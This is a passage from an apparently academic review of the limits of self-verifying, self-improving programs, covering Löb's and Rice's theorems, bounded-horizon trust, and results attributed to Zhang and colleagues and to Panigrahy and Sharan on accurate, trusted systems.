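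The argument relies only on the fact that a finite set of tests leaves infinitely many inputs untested, and needs neither Rice's theorem nor Löb's. It applies even to a well-designed successor if the parent only tests it, because a bad program could have produced the same results. He does not claim that such a program is likely to arise by accident, and he treats whether a given system will produce one as an empirical question. The question is most pressing for systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which choose rewrites by their benchmark scores.

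Gumbau Mezquita goes further and argues that any verifier that finishes must have such a blind spot, because it can inspect only a limited part of the behaviour. But a verifier can also read the code, so it doesn't have to observe the thermostat at every temperature to prove that the room stays mild.

He also points out that a system that acts before the gate returns its verdict will act without a certificate for a while. A parent can avoid this by waiting for the verdict before starting the successor.

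### Trust within a limited horizon

Zhang and colleagues design a program that simulates its own text for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a new version. Their Theorem A3 states that no procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it reaches a given level of performance. This is Rice's theorem applied to successors, and a parent program can still choose a successor that it can judge. Zhang and colleagues respond to the limit by evaluating only behaviour within the step limit, as Moser and colleagues do in their bounded version.

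They deal with the Löbian obstacle much more briefly. They write that their construction needs only "approximate successor trust" over the same horizon, but they do not define this term or prove a theorem about it, so its meaning is unclear.

It might mean that the parent runs the successor up to the limit. The parent then needs no trust sentence, because it gets the result directly. Suppose the limit is 1000 steps and the suggester of the register successor takes 5000 steps to find a proof. The run ends with the registers untouched and gives the parent no information about the pair that arrives later. A limit of 6000 steps might be enough to reach the pair, but by then the parent has done all the successor's work.

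Alternatively, the parent might trust the successor's proofs up to a certain length. T can prove the trust sentences for such proofs, but the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that T's own proofs of these sentences can be long. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how long. They avoid the obstacle on the first reading by giving up trust in unseen reasoning, but on the second they still have to show that the parent has enough resources to prove the trust sentences.

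Their appendix describes a different version, which requires a proof about the machine's whole remaining life before it accepts a rewrite. They prove this version equivalent to the Gödel machine, so it has the same guarantee of optimality. Its horizon limits only how long the program searches at a stretch, while the proofs cover everything that happens afterwards. This version therefore faces the Löbian obstacle again when a rewrite changes the proof searcher. The other version avoids the obstacle but lacks the guarantee.

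Zhang and colleagues suggest that both limits arise because a system lacks a faithful model of itself. The exact copy is evidence against this, because a parent can have a complete description of itself and the copy and still be unable to prove the trust sentence. The contrary program also depends on complete knowledge of the gate. A better self-model removes neither limit.

They also claim that no safety rule written into a program's own text is secure, which would include the guard on the registers, so protection has to come from outside, for example from a human veto. This claim rests on their Theorem A1, according to which a self-improving program of their kind can reach every possible text through a series of rewrites. In the proof, they replace the program's own method of choosing rewrites with one that goes through all texts in order, and its evaluator with one that accepts everything.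 But by their definition of a rewrite, the program's current text determines its next version, so a program whose method never touches the guard will keep it. Protection from outside may still be wise, because programmers make mistakes and hardware can fail, but the theorem does not show that it is necessary.

### What trust adds

Panigrahy and Sharan call a system accurate if every answer it gives is right, though it may answer "don't know" any number of times. People trust a system if they assume it is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Their Theorem 5 states that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

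For the proof, let A be a system that judges whether programs halt on every input. A record of A's run on a program P is a finite text, and a machine can check it step by step. Now consider a program G whose input consists of a program P and such a record:

1. Check whether the record is a genuine run of A on P that ends with the answer "P halts on every input". If not, stop.
2. Run P on this same input and return a different output.

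If A is accurate, G halts on every input, because G reaches step 2 only when A has approved P. But an accurate A can never approve G. If it did, we could run G on its own text and the record of the approval, and G would have to return an output different from the output it returns. A therefore has to answer "don't know" about G, even though G always halts.

Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this argument and conclude that G always halts. The human has this assumption, but A lacks it. It works like the extra axiom that T is consistent, which let a parent approve the register successor. The assumption is only as reliable as the reasons for it. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on tests, and if the tests have missed an error, the human's proof starts from a false premise.

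Despite what their title might suggest, Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that Gödel's theorem shows humans can do something that machines cannot. Any other program that assumes A is accurate can draw the same conclusion about G. Extending A to solve G only leads to a new program like G, just as repairing a gate led to a new contrary program.

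The construction is close to Rice's theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan's Theorem 22 extends the result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack, for systems that always halt and do not themselves bring the property about. The proof uses a contrary program, so for every reliable gate that may answer "unsure", there is some good program that it cannot approve.

The role of trust is closer to Löb's theorem. Suppose A is accurate and approves every program for which it finds a proof in T. If T could prove that A is accurate, it could also prove that G always halts. A would then approve G, which is impossible. So T cannot prove that a system relying on T's proofs is accurate.

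The connection is clearer without the contrary step. The launcher is a program like G, except that in step 2 it returns P's output unchanged. It runs only programs that A has approved, much as a successor might act only on its parent's proofs. If A is accurate, the launcher always halts, but A cannot approve it. If A did, the launcher, given its own text and a record of its approval, would run itself on the same input, and so on forever. A therefore has to withhold approval from an ordinary-looking program that relies on A's verdicts.

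This argument does not apply to the thermostat and the guarded programs, because they do not call the system that evaluates them. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their examples are worst cases and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that call the system may not be implausible once systems have general abilities. A successor that contains its parent's verifier is one such program.

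Here too, a time limit makes the problem solvable in principle, so the remaining question is how much computation it takes. Much as in Pérez-Acle's result, for any limit of N steps there is a program about which an accurate A has to answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for almost N steps. Someone who trusts A can avoid most of that computation by using a short proof that the program will not halt in time, but this depends entirely on A being accurate.

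Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that answer probabilistically. Their program runs the system many times to estimate how often it answers "halts", and then does the opposite. If the system answers "halts" 80 per cent of the time, the program almost always runs forever, and if 20 per cent, it almost always halts. Both answers are far from the truth, so a system that always finishes and must stay within 25 percentage points of the truth can never answer "halts".

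This requirement applies to each program separately, which is stricter than the usual meaning of calibration. We normally call a forecaster calibrated if about 80 per cent of the events they consider 80 per cent likely happen. A system can meet that standard and still be badly wrong about one contrived program. The theorem therefore does not rule out an agent that acts on probabilities, such as one that estimates how reliable its own proofs are, as long as it can tolerate occasional errors of this kind.
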